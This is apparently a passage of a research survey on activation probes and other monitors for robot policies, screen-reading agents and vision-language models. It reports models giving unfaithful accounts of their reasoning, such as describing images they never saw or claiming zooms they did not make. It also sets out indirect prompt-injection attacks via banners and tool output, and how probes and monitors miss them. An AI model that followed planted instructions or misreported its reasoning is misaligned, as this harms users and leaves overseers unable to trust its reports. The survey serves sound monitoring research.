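| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The π0.5 figure covers 1,968 episodes. Random activations of the same length produced movement in A's direction only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. For X-VLA and GR00T, the third column uses the gripper's velocity rather than the commanded actions, which may explain some of the difference between the columns. The sixth model, ACT, takes no instructions, and the injection had no effect on it.

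Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The injected activations made the arm carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with 1 of 48 for random activations. They then moved the object 10–15 cm from where it was during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, grasped once and let go, closing on air or on whichever block was there.

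They conclude that the policy has learned movements tied to fixed positions. The injection results give much less support for this than they appear to. The overwritten layers are the last two of 18, so nothing after them can look at the scene again. The injection fixes the estimates v₁ to v₁₀, and the equation for flow matching then gives the new plan a′ from the new starting noise ε′:

a′ = ε′ + (a − ε)

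If the noise is the same, a′ = a, and the robot repeats the recorded commands exactly. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, and they deliberately reused the noise on the real arm. Even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would have gone to the old position under this injection. Without the injection, the policy they tested reached the object at its new position.

The figure of 99.6% therefore mainly shows that the expert's last layers contain movement commands rather than a goal such as "pick up the cup". A robot can also count as following task A without retracing A's path. In a test of 54 episodes, 87% still counted as following task A when the recorded steps were shuffled. Comparing the shapes of whole paths gave a lower but still high figure, about 91% on one set of tasks.

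The contrast with SmolVLA is also uncertain, because the researchers replaced the whole residual stream in π0.5 but could replace only what the MLPs added to it in SmolVLA. SmolVLA might be less resistant if they replaced its whole residual stream too.

Behaviour is better evidence of replay. When other researchers moved the objects in LIBERO, π0.5's success fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Grant and colleagues also found that changing the object's name in the instruction did not significantly change where the arm ended up. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes, yet linear probes identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. So a monitor that reads the instruction from the activations would not reveal that the robot is about to ignore it.

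### Steering the goal

Injecting activations earlier lets the policy use its visual input. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler in a scene where ten tasks were possible. They then computed a single direction from the average difference between the real instruction and the filler, and added it to the activations at layer 2 of π0.5's VLM. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 for the real instruction, 12 for the filler alone, 6 for a random direction and 2 for the direction for a different task.

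This is a strong result for a simple method from text transformers. But a single direction failed on SmolVLA, where each position in the instruction needed its own edit. On OpenVLA-OFT, separate edits for each position did little better than the filler alone (8 of 30 episodes against 6). No other instruction competed with the edits, and the researchers computed them in the same scene they used for testing. Moving the objects before applying the edit would test for replay better than the original injection did. If the arm went to the new position, the edit would encode a goal, and if it went to the old one, the policy would be tying that goal to a place.

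Steering can also aim directly at task success. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* uses a few successful and failed episodes to find the subspaces that matter for a task, then uses those subspaces to steer the policy's activations.

### Warning of failure while the robot runs

A monitor only has to detect that something is going wrong. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, June 2026) tested whether linear probes could do this for OpenVLA. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate on five LIBERO tasks from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren trained a probe on MLP activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure, then tested it on the failed episodes.

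At layer 16, the probe ranked a step within 15 steps of failure above an earlier one 97.2% of the time. A monitor that used the difference between average activations in failed and successful episodes did so 65.4% of the time. A third method, which needs no access to activations, adds small disturbances to the image and measures how much the robot's actions change. It scored 49.6%, no better than chance. When the camera image shook instead of being partly covered, the same probe scored 68.9%.

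The probe beat the baseline in this comparison, but the test was easy in two ways. The training and test episodes shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe could have learned to recognise particular episodes. Steps before a failure also tend to come late in an episode, especially since the researchers counted a timeout as the failure when they detected no earlier event. A predictor that used only the time step might therefore do well, but they did not report one as a baseline. They acknowledge that the probe could be tracking progress through the task.

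Used as an alarm, the best probe also gave frequent warnings on unaltered images, averaging 3.32 per episode with the threshold at the top 5% of scores from those same images. Some of these warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 episodes even without the rectangle. But the threshold came from the same episodes, so the false-alarm rate on new ones is unknown.

Mahato and Ren describe two related monitors. SAFE trains a failure detector on a VLA policy's internal features and tests it on unseen tasks, which is closer to what an operator needs. FAIL-Detect learns without examples of failure. A convincing comparison would run all of these on new episodes, alongside a clock and a second model that watches the camera, and count how many failures each catches at the same false alarm rate. It would also measure how much time each warning leaves to stop the arm.

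## Using activation probes to monitor agents that read screens

As with robot policies, a probe on a computer-use agent's activations could give a warning before the agent acts. But other people write much of what this agent reads, so an attacker can put an instruction on a web page or in an email and hope that the agent obeys it instead of its user. This attack is known as indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, warns that instructions in images may override the user's.

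### Building the probe

The builder of a probe first has to choose what it should detect: that hostile instructions are on the screen, that the agent is about to obey them, or that it is about to do harm for any reason. The presence of hostile instructions is the easiest to label, because a researcher who plants them knows which steps contain them. To label obedience or harm, someone has to let the agent act and check what it did. But a probe that detects hostile instructions will also give a warning when the agent has noticed the attack and is ignoring it.

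The next step is to collect paired traces, which are records of the same task with and without the planted instruction. Li, Fan and Zhuang (June 2026) did this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks. They planted instructions in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's accessibility tree (a text description of its elements), and in text returned by a tool. At every step they gave the model the correct history so far, even if it would have acted differently, so the paired runs differed only in the planted instruction and its effects.

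The builder also has to choose which tokens and which layer the probe reads. Whether an instruction is hostile depends on what the user asked for, so the probe should read a token that can attend to both the request and the screen. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, read the activation at the start of the assistant's turn, when the model has processed the whole input but written nothing. In the two models they examined more closely, the signal was strongest near this point and weaker after the model had written a tool call. The best layer varied between models (the 2nd of 32 in one, the 38th of 78 in another, and later still in others), so the builder has to find it by testing each layer on validation data.

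Li and colleagues instead combined six layers and five ways of selecting or averaging tokens, which gave 107,520 numbers per step. They trained a linear probe on 48 tasks, each with one attacked step, and tested it on 20 others. With so many inputs and so few attacks, a probe can fit almost any labels. When they shuffled the training labels, the probe still separated the training data perfectly, but it scored 0.492 on the real test labels, which is about chance. They split the data by task, which is essential because the probe could otherwise recognise tasks from training.

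### The scrambled banner

On the banner attacks, the probe reached an AUC of 0.998, meaning it almost always ranked an attacked step above a clean one. At a threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, it gave false alarms on only 0.5% of clean steps. But the clean screenshots had no banner, so the probe could have been detecting the banner rather than the attack.

To test this, Li and colleagues put other banners on the same screenshots, in the same position, font and colour, and scored them with the same probe:

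| Banner | AUC against clean screens | AUC of the hostile banner against this one | Hostile banner scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instruction | 0.998 | – | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 | 11 of 20 tasks |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 | 18 of 20 tasks |
| Rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 | 20 of 20 tasks |

The rectangle test rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe detects anything covering part of the screen. The scrambled banner shows that a meaningless string is enough to produce the main reported score. The harmless instruction is less clear. The hostile banner usually scored higher than it did, so Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that the probe responds partly to meaning.

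Typography may explain the scores better than meaning does. The scrambled text kept the attacks' characters, punctuation and mix of capitals, and it scored as high as they did. If meaning had raised the score, scrambling should have lowered it. The harmless instructions had different wording and scored lower. But the sample is small. It included only five harmless instructions, and the 95% interval for the scrambled comparison runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference is still possible.

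An earlier planned test did not reveal the problem. Its harmless banner differed from the attacks in colour, length and style, and the probe hardly distinguished it from a clean screen (0.537). That result alone would have suggested that the probe ignores harmless banners. A control banner has to match the attack in everything except the property being tested.

On the two kinds of text attack, the probe scored 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used just four values scored 1.000 on both. The values were the step number, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean twin. The last value alone separates the two classes, because it is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one. The paired test can therefore be solved without reading the text. This doesn't show that the probe relied on length, since a probe that could recover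 the added length would have scored much higher. An operator could not use the classifier, because real traffic has no clean twins.

A comparison with harmless inserted text of roughly the same length is a better test of the probe. The probe should have scored the attack higher, but it usually scored the harmless text higher (AUCs of 0.355 and 0.362).

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the controls after seeing the 0.998 result and tested only one model on one benchmark. Their labels record whether an instruction was present, not whether the agent obeyed it. They could not test the probe as a trigger for stopping the agent, because only 0.5% of the model's outputs were valid actions in the benchmark's format. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, a shorter version of the study, also stresses that the controls do not prove that the probe ignores content.

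The result also applies only to this probe, and Qwen2.5-VL may still represent the difference between hostile and harmless banners. Every banner in the training data was hostile, so training never rewarded the probe for telling the two apart. The obvious remedy is to add scrambled and harmless banners, labelled as clean, to the training data. If the new probe picked out hostile banners with wording it had never seen, that would show that the activations contain the difference.

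### Whether text probes have the same fault

Probes for text can have the same fault, because planting an instruction always changes more than the meaning of the input, and a probe can learn any of those changes. A probe trained on text may also miss attacks in images. When Li and colleagues trained probes on both kinds of text attack and tested them on the banners, the AUC was 0.512, close to chance. Since the text probes were weak to begin with, this is only slight evidence that the model represents text and image attacks differently.

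Dong and colleagues got much better results on text, with eight models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that work with email, files and other tools, using 8 combinations of environment, system prompt and attack. They tested the probes on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. They reported results from the layer that did best on this test, which slightly inflates the figures. A probe for one of the models also scored 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks.

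They suggest that the banner study's small dataset encouraged shortcuts. With few training examples, their own probe did much better on the training data than on the new combinations, and the gap narrowed as they added examples. Testing on new combinations rules out clues peculiar to one attack or environment. But every new attack is still an instruction inserted into a tool's output, so the probe could still rely on a clue common to all inserted instructions. One could test for this with ordinary emails that ask the reader to do something, such as approve a budget.

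Dong and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite the attacks until the agent followed them. The probes still detected these attacks almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested. The attacks were rewritten to fool the agent rather than the probe, so an attacker who also tried to evade the probe might escape detection more often. The experiment shows that a model can represent an attack and still follow it. Adding a short reminder to the agent's reasoning when the probe score was high reduced the success rate of difficult attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero.

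Predicting what an agent will do is harder than detecting what it has read. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, report three negative results on text:

- In Llama-3.1-8B, features taken at the end of an unsafe opening that the researchers had written for the model identified the prompt's subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the commoner outcome. Probes trained on one subject area gave no improvement on another in five of six cases.
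- In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. It never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text.
- In Gemma-3-27B, they used directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. Two prompts with the same beginning had indistinguishable activations until the prompts diverged. Steering with the emotion directions was also less distinctive when compared with unrelated directions, such as those for cats or weather.

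In any model that reads from left to right, two inputs that begin the same way produce the same activations up to the point where they differ. No probe can therefore predict an action that depends on something the agent has not yet read, so a monitor has to run again after every screenshot.

### Seeing the target and clicking below it

An agent can also do damage without an attacker if it clicks the wrong button. In *Interpreting Vision Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Zheng and colleagues asked the computer-use model UI-TARS 1.5 to click a coloured square on a plain grey background. Each square filled one patch of a 17 × 17 grid. Over 1,445 images, the model clicked the right patch 413 times (29%) and the patch just below it 837 times (58%). The paper gives the error rate as about 50%, but by these counts it is 71%.

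A logit lens showed that the model became confident of its digits in the last two layers, even when they were wrong. But linear probes at around layer 14 recovered the square's true position to within 10 pixels on average. In late layers, a probe also predicted with 80% balanced accuracy whether the model was about to click one patch too low. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model represents both the right and the wrong location, and that its late layers select the wrong one.

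An experiment patched activations between two images, one with the square at (154, 154) and the other with it at (238, 238), to find where the model determines the click position. Patching at the token that opens the coordinates, in layers 21 to 25, strongly shifted the prediction for the first digit from 1 towards 2. These layers come after the ones where the probes read the true position best, which fits the idea that an error arises between the two sets of layers.

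There is good evidence that the model represents the correct location, but weaker evidence that it separately represents the wrong one. Probes for the model's own click were off by 16–20 pixels. A probe that read only the true position and always added one patch (28 pixels) could do about as well, since it would be off by about 10 pixels plus its error in reading the true position. The patching experiment also measured the first digit of the horizontal coordinate, whereas the model's error is vertical. A better test would patch between a run with a correct click and one with a click that is too low, and measure the digits of the vertical coordinate.

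A monitor could compare the position decoded at layer 14 with the position of the click and pause the agent when the two differ. On this task, moving every click up by one patch would be simpler and would roughly double the accuracy. That would be risky on real pages. Neo and colleagues suspect the downward bias may be useful there, because the things an agent needs to click often lie below the feature that draws attention.

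### Setting the threshold

How useful an alarm is depends on how common attacks are, which AUC doesn't take into account. Suppose one step in 10,000 contains an attack, and a probe keeps the rates from the banner test, catching 95% of attacks with false alarms on 0.5% of clean steps. In a million steps, the probe would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and give about 5,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 would be real. An agent that takes 20 clean steps per task would be interrupted by a false alarm in about one task in ten.

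The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. The banner study's test had only 200 clean steps, too few to measure a rate that low. Even with no false alarms in 200 independent steps, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean steps without a false alarm. These steps should come from ordinary use, including pages with cookie notices, advertisements and other harmless banners.

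A second monitor that checks the first one's alarms can make a higher false-alarm rate acceptable. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 86 real alarms and 50 false ones would remain. The second monitor could be a language model that reads the agent's actions, and it would run on about 5,100 steps instead of a million.

### Monitors that read only outputs

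Language models have a mixed record as monitors of computer-use agents. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, gave nine models 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and asked four models to detect the harm:

| What the monitor judged | Average detected |
|---|---|
| Computer tasks, from the actions alone | 65% |
| Computer tasks, from the actions, the agent's reasoning and the user's instruction | 77% |
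| Common harmful requests, such as writing fake news, with the same information | 94% |

Individual actions often look harmless. For example, copying a folder of pictures could be a backup or the first step in stealing them. Tian and colleagues attribute the gain in the second row to the agent's reasoning, but those monitors were also given the user's harmful instruction, which could account for much of the gain. The first row excludes tasks that the agent refused immediately. Summarising the actions before judging them improved detection by up to 13%.

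These figures can't be compared directly with a probe's AUC. Every task was harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. The monitors were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But these agents worked in a terminal, where the commands are readable. A monitor of screen-reading agents also needs the screenshots to interpret an output such as "click (412, 300)".

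### What the laboratories have deployed

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes as the first stage of a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade allows requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. It used the language model in about 8% of cases and made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

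Their main difficulty was long inputs, where a few harmful tokens can get lost among thousands of others. One solution was to replace averages with maxima:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is token j's activation after a small network has processed it, and each vₕ is a learned direction. Screenshots pose the same problem because a line of hostile text, like the small ball in a video clip, may cover only a few image tokens. The drawback is that one harmless token with a high score can now cause a false alarm.

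Kramár and colleagues monitored only the input to Gemini. Their nine kinds of test data differ in length, number of turns and type of attack, and none is specifically about images or computer use.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar cascade that reads both the input and the output, and reports that combining linear probes with separate classifiers improved detection. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that the Anthropic and Google systems both target misuse by users, not misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic argues in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* that attackers find internal representations much harder to manipulate than outputs. Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic, since their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

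Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers computer use. It describes a probe on Claude's activations that screens all traffic for cyber misuse, and "prompt injection probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The card explains what the prompt injection probes look for, but not whether they read activations or, if they do, whether those include the activations of image tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* says that the classifiers for the company's browser agent look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements.

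The card gives the share of attacks that succeeded with the injection probes off and on. An outside company, Gray Swan, supplied an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios. All these models were reasoning before they acted:

| Model | Coding, stronger attacker | Screen-based computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 0.07% → 0.07% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 2.50% → 1.93% |
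| Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 0.18% → 0.18% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 2.25% → 1.46% |

For three of the four models, the probes stopped a much larger share of the coding attacks than of the on-screen attacks. The probes may work less well on screenshots, but the two tests used different attackers and scenarios. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, and a success rate of 0.07% is two successes in 2,800 attempts, which leaves almost nothing for a probe to prevent. In the coding test, an older model answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 because another safeguard had redirected them. A more direct test would present the same hostile instructions once as text and once in a screenshot.

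In browser tests that exposed Claude to attacks in screenshots or page text, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with no safeguards in place. None succeeded in "auto mode", which combines the injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic did not report the probes' effect separately in that test, so the classifier may have stopped some or all of those attacks.

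## Checking whether a multimodal model's answer came from the image

Probes for hostile screen content cover only one way a screen-reading agent can go wrong. An overseer also needs to know whether the agent's answer came from the screen. Overseers of text agents often check the source of an answer by reading the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), but that reasoning can omit whatever decided the answer. Images make such omissions harder to notice. A model can describe a picture it did not use, or base its answer on a visual detail it does not mention.

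### A test with edited images

Suppose an agent looks at a screenshot of an order page and reports that the customer has paid, because "the status label is green". An overseer can test this in five steps:

1. Run the same input several times, to learn how much the answer and the reasoning vary by chance.
2. Turn the label red and leave the text alone.
3. Restore the image and change the text, for example by adding a note that the payment failed.
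4. Remove the image without telling the model.
5. Pass the original image through the same editing tool without changing its content, to check that the tool itself does not alter the answer.

Step 2 has four possible outcomes:

| Answer changes | Reasoning changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The answer depends on the label, and the reasoning reports it |
| Yes | No | The label affected the answer, but the reasoning leaves this out |
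| No | Yes | The model registered the label, but something else decided the answer |
| No | No | The model did not use the label |

Step 4 is the easiest to run at scale. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying any. Each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images, and their explanations looked no different from their usual ones.

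Guessing accounts for part of that 70–80%. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% with the images could keep 71% of its score by guessing at random. The wording of the questions must also have contained clues to the answers. The researchers trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, and on new questions it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

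When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Overseers should therefore remove the image without telling the model, or they will underestimate how much it can answer from text.

### Whether the explanation mentions what mattered

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, from September 2026, automates step 2. In this study (2026), researchers built about 5,300 test cases from about 3,400 pictures, using an image editor to remove one small object in each case. They gave both versions of the picture to eight VLMs and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

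shift = ½ Σ |pₖ − p′ₖ|

If the probabilities of three answers change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. A language model then checked whether the VLM's explanations mentioned the object. The main score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. It is high if explanations mention the objects that affect the answer probabilities and omit those that do not.

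The correlations were low, averaging 0.20 and 0.13 on the two datasets when the model reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when it answered first and explained afterwards. The higher correlations for explanations written after the answer are surprising, and noise may account for part of the difference. For one model, the researchers also ran step 5. Passing the image through the editor without removing anything produced an average shift of 0.035 when the model answered first and 0.079 when it reasoned first. Removing the object raised both figures by about 0.06. Reasoning first therefore adds variation unrelated to the object, which would lower the correlation even if the explanations were equally faithful.

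The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes where possible, so the results may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 3,000 pairs of pictures that differ in an object's colour, position or presence. They asked each model whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Several open models contradicted themselves less often on the hard pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B falling from 23.0% to 12.2%.

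On image pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V detected that something had changed 92.5% of the time, but its reasoning scored only 58.3% for agreement with the actual changes. Lv and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and reasoning. However, a model can detect that two pictures differ but misperceive how, and its reasoning can then faithfully report the misperception. The score measures whether the reasoning is accurate, not whether it reveals how the model reached its answer.

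One explanation for some failures is that the model's attention to the image fades. In Qwen2.5-VL, the system prompt takes much of the attention in early layers, and the share going to image tokens falls further as the reasoning gets longer. Some decline is inevitable, because attention weights sum to one and are spread over more tokens as the text grows. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would show whether the decline causes errors. The proposed fix boosts attention to the image, weakens the MLP layers and favours words whose probability drops when key regions are hidden. It raised consistency from 38.2% to 43.8% and the reasoning score from 29.5% to 33.7%, but these results don't show which of the three changes helped.

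### Misleading text beside the picture

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a version of step 3. They used mathematics problems whose whole question appears in the image, and added a misleading text hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. They kept only problems that the model usually solved without a hint. Most hints made the models more likely to choose the wrong answer.

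A second model then monitored the reasoning. In one condition, the researchers told the monitor that there might be a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they asked only whether the answer relied mainly on text or on the image. The first question was easier for the monitor to answer when the reasoning came from models trained to reason at length. These models often mentioned the hint, but they also worked it into a fluent account that looked like reasoning about the diagram. The second question was easier for ordinary models, because their shorter reasoning visibly conflicted with the image.

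An overseer normally faces the second question, because nobody tells them which misleading text is present. GPT-5.4-mini did no better as a monitor than Qwen3-VL-32B, though this check covered only one kind of hint and two models. A much stronger monitor that can inspect the image might do better.

The study also followed 18 VLMs through their reasoning and found that they often settled on an answer within the first few steps. On the mathematics problems, though, reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate as the researchers let them use more of their reasoning.

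### Probing for answers that ignore the image

If the words look the same either way, activations might reveal the difference. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried this in June 2026. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model said that it couldn't tell. To prevent a probe from simply recognising the topic, they reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. These are the accuracies of classifiers trained on such pairs from three benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%:

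| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the answer | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| Linear probe on the run with the image | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Linear probe on the difference between runs with and without the image | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The last row is the least useful, although it looks best, because anyone who has run the model both ways can compare the two answers directly, which is how the researchers made the labels. The fair comparison is between the first two rows, where the probe gains 7 to 9 points. When the researchers trained on all labelled answers instead of matched pairs, the classifier that read the words beat the linear probe on both models.

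The labels for whether an answer came from the image are also uncertain. A model might guess "no pneumonia" without an X-ray and give the same answer with one because the image shows healthy lungs. Replacing the X-ray with one that shows pneumonia would determine whether the model uses the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it forms a false picture internally. Their evidence is that probes worked best on the benchmark where the question text helped least. They call this a hypothesis, and testing it would require steering or patching. They also found no signal in the image encoder, but there could not be one within a matched pair, because both questions come with the same image and the encoder processes it without the question.

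### Models that crop and draw

Some models crop, zoom or draw as they reason, so an overseer can check their pictures as well as their words. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three models that zoom by secretly replacing the first crop. When the new crop did not contain the object in question, 98.8% of DeepEyes's responses and 56.9% of PixelReasoner's still reported it as present. CodeV's responses instead reported the object as absent from 87.9% of the crops that did contain it.

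They then repeated DeepEyes's training to see how the fault develops. False claims rose from 51.7% to 100%, while accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on one benchmark. This is probably because the training rewarded correct answers and the model got better at answering before it zoomed. A developer could see accuracy improve throughout training without noticing that the model's comments on the crops had become worthless.

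To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on questions where the right crop still improved its accuracy. For 94.5% of the replaced crops, the trained model correctly identified whether the object was present, and it also became more accurate. The training data also included questions made unanswerable by hiding the object, which may have taught the model to report when something is missing.

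Other training methods could make the record less reliable by design. In *Thinking Without Images* (2026), a teacher model receives zoomed-in crops, with instructions not to mention them and to describe the zooming as a mental operation. A model that learns from this teacher may write that it zoomed in when it did not.

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, studied drawing. They gave four models 1,200 problems in 12 categories. The models could ask an outside tool to mark up the picture, for example by adding a line to a diagram. The researchers compared ordinary written reasoning with planning a drawing that nobody made, receiving the drawing, and receiving a plausible but wrong one:

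| Model | Words only | Plan only | Drawing | Wrong drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Drawings gave little or no overall benefit, but the models did use them. In 3D scenes, wrong drawings lowered average accuracy from about 64% to 50%. On geometry, GPT-5.5 scored 81% with words only, 46% with the requested drawings and 55% with wrong ones. The tool often failed to draw what the model asked for, which partly explains why the requested drawings could lower accuracy. Yan and colleagues report that wrong drawings changed 33–54% of answers. A second run with the same drawing would show how many of those changes were due to chance.

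Better generated images seem to make answers more accurate. In an audit of 120 generated images in *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026), the agent answered correctly 87% of the time when the image showed what it had asked for, and 43% when it did not. Scene difficulty may explain some of this gap, since easy scenes can be easier both to draw and to answer questions about, but choosing the best of ten images also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on one task from 51% to 59%. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) tests this more cleanly by keeping the model and its written reasoning fixed and changing only the generated image.

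### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some newer models reason partly in vectors instead of words. The model feeds an activation back in as its next input several times before it answers. For these steps, an overseer has no sentence to check or image crop to replace. Anyone with access to the model can still inspect the vectors, but nobody knows in advance what they should mean.

So far, the vectors seem to do little in most of these models. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied three methods that place such vectors between two learned markers. Replacing the vectors with zeros, random values or fixed values changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Another test removed the image from one model's input and inserted the vectors that the model had produced with the image present. Accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 27.6%, compared with 84.5% with the image,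 though few examples were suitable for this test. For two of the methods, deleting the vectors but keeping the markers usually preserved 78–100% of the correct answers that had seemed to depend on the vectors.

Guo and colleagues also inserted vectors from one question into another, and the model gave the first question's answer 5.3–12.7% of the time. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, which is too high because a model that gets 80% of four-option questions right gives each wrong option only about 7% of the time. The result still suggests that little information moved with the vectors.

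Two other studies support this conclusion. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports little or no causal effect in four designs. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports that using one model's vectors as the only input produced worse answers than guessing from the question.

*UniVLR* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It describes a model that writes no reasoning, and the model's accuracy falls when researchers disturb its vectors. Those vectors resemble image tokens more than words, so a method such as LatentLens, which can read image tokens, would be worth trying on them. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) hides parts of the picture to see which regions each vector responds to. This shows where the information came from, but not what the vector represents or whether the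 answer depends on it. Such tools will be needed more if developers succeed in moving more of the reasoning into the vectors.

### When the page and the pixels disagree

Many screen-reading agents receive a screenshot together with a text list of the page's elements. The two can disagree when the page updates between captures. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen et al., July 2026) tested which one agents rely on. In one example, a button reads "Reservations" on the screen, but the researchers changed its entry in the list to "Budget Truck".

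Seven models answered from the screenshot alone with 85–93% accuracy. The researchers then added the conflicting structure to the cases each model had read correctly. The models switched to the false text in 30–75% of those cases, with GPT-5.4 at 51%. People given the same material switched 3% of the time.

Even without any editing, four open models reported an outdated value in 38–88% of cases where a clock, price or counter on a live page had changed since the page's structure was captured. They rarely followed the structure when it described the element instead of containing an old copy of its text.

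To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues erased the conflicting value from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's input embeddings. In 63% of the cases where the model had followed the structure, its answer returned to what the screen showed. Erasing the same number of random structure tokens did this in 3% of them. They also cite gradients as evidence that the image still influenced the model, but a gradient is almost never exactly zero, so the erasure is the stronger evidence.

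In short web tasks that needed at least two steps, the agents failed 97–100% of the time after acting on one false entry in the first step, even though everything they saw afterwards was correct.

Telling GPT-5.4 to treat the screenshot as authoritative cut its rate from 51% to 5% when it only had to report a value. A similar instruction barely helped open models that act by choosing an element from the list, because they can't act without it. Agents that output screen coordinates mostly avoided the problem, but they could still act on an entry that existed only in the structure. The most useful defence cropped the chosen element, checked whether the pixels matched the goal, and searched the screen again if they did not. It reduced errors on the false-text tasks from 96–100% to 56–75%.

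The agent's own report was informative in this study, because the frontier model never claimed to have used the pixels when it had followed the structure. Asking an agent which source it used takes little effort, but a developer should check its answer against edited screens before relying on it.

### Where probes add to the text, and where neither helps

Probes are most useful for locating an error that the written answer has already revealed, as when Gemma-3-4B counted five fingers on a six-fingered hand. For a screen agent, a probe could read a value from the image tokens and flag any mismatch with the value in the structure. It would need to work better than the simpler check of cropping the element and asking a model to read it.

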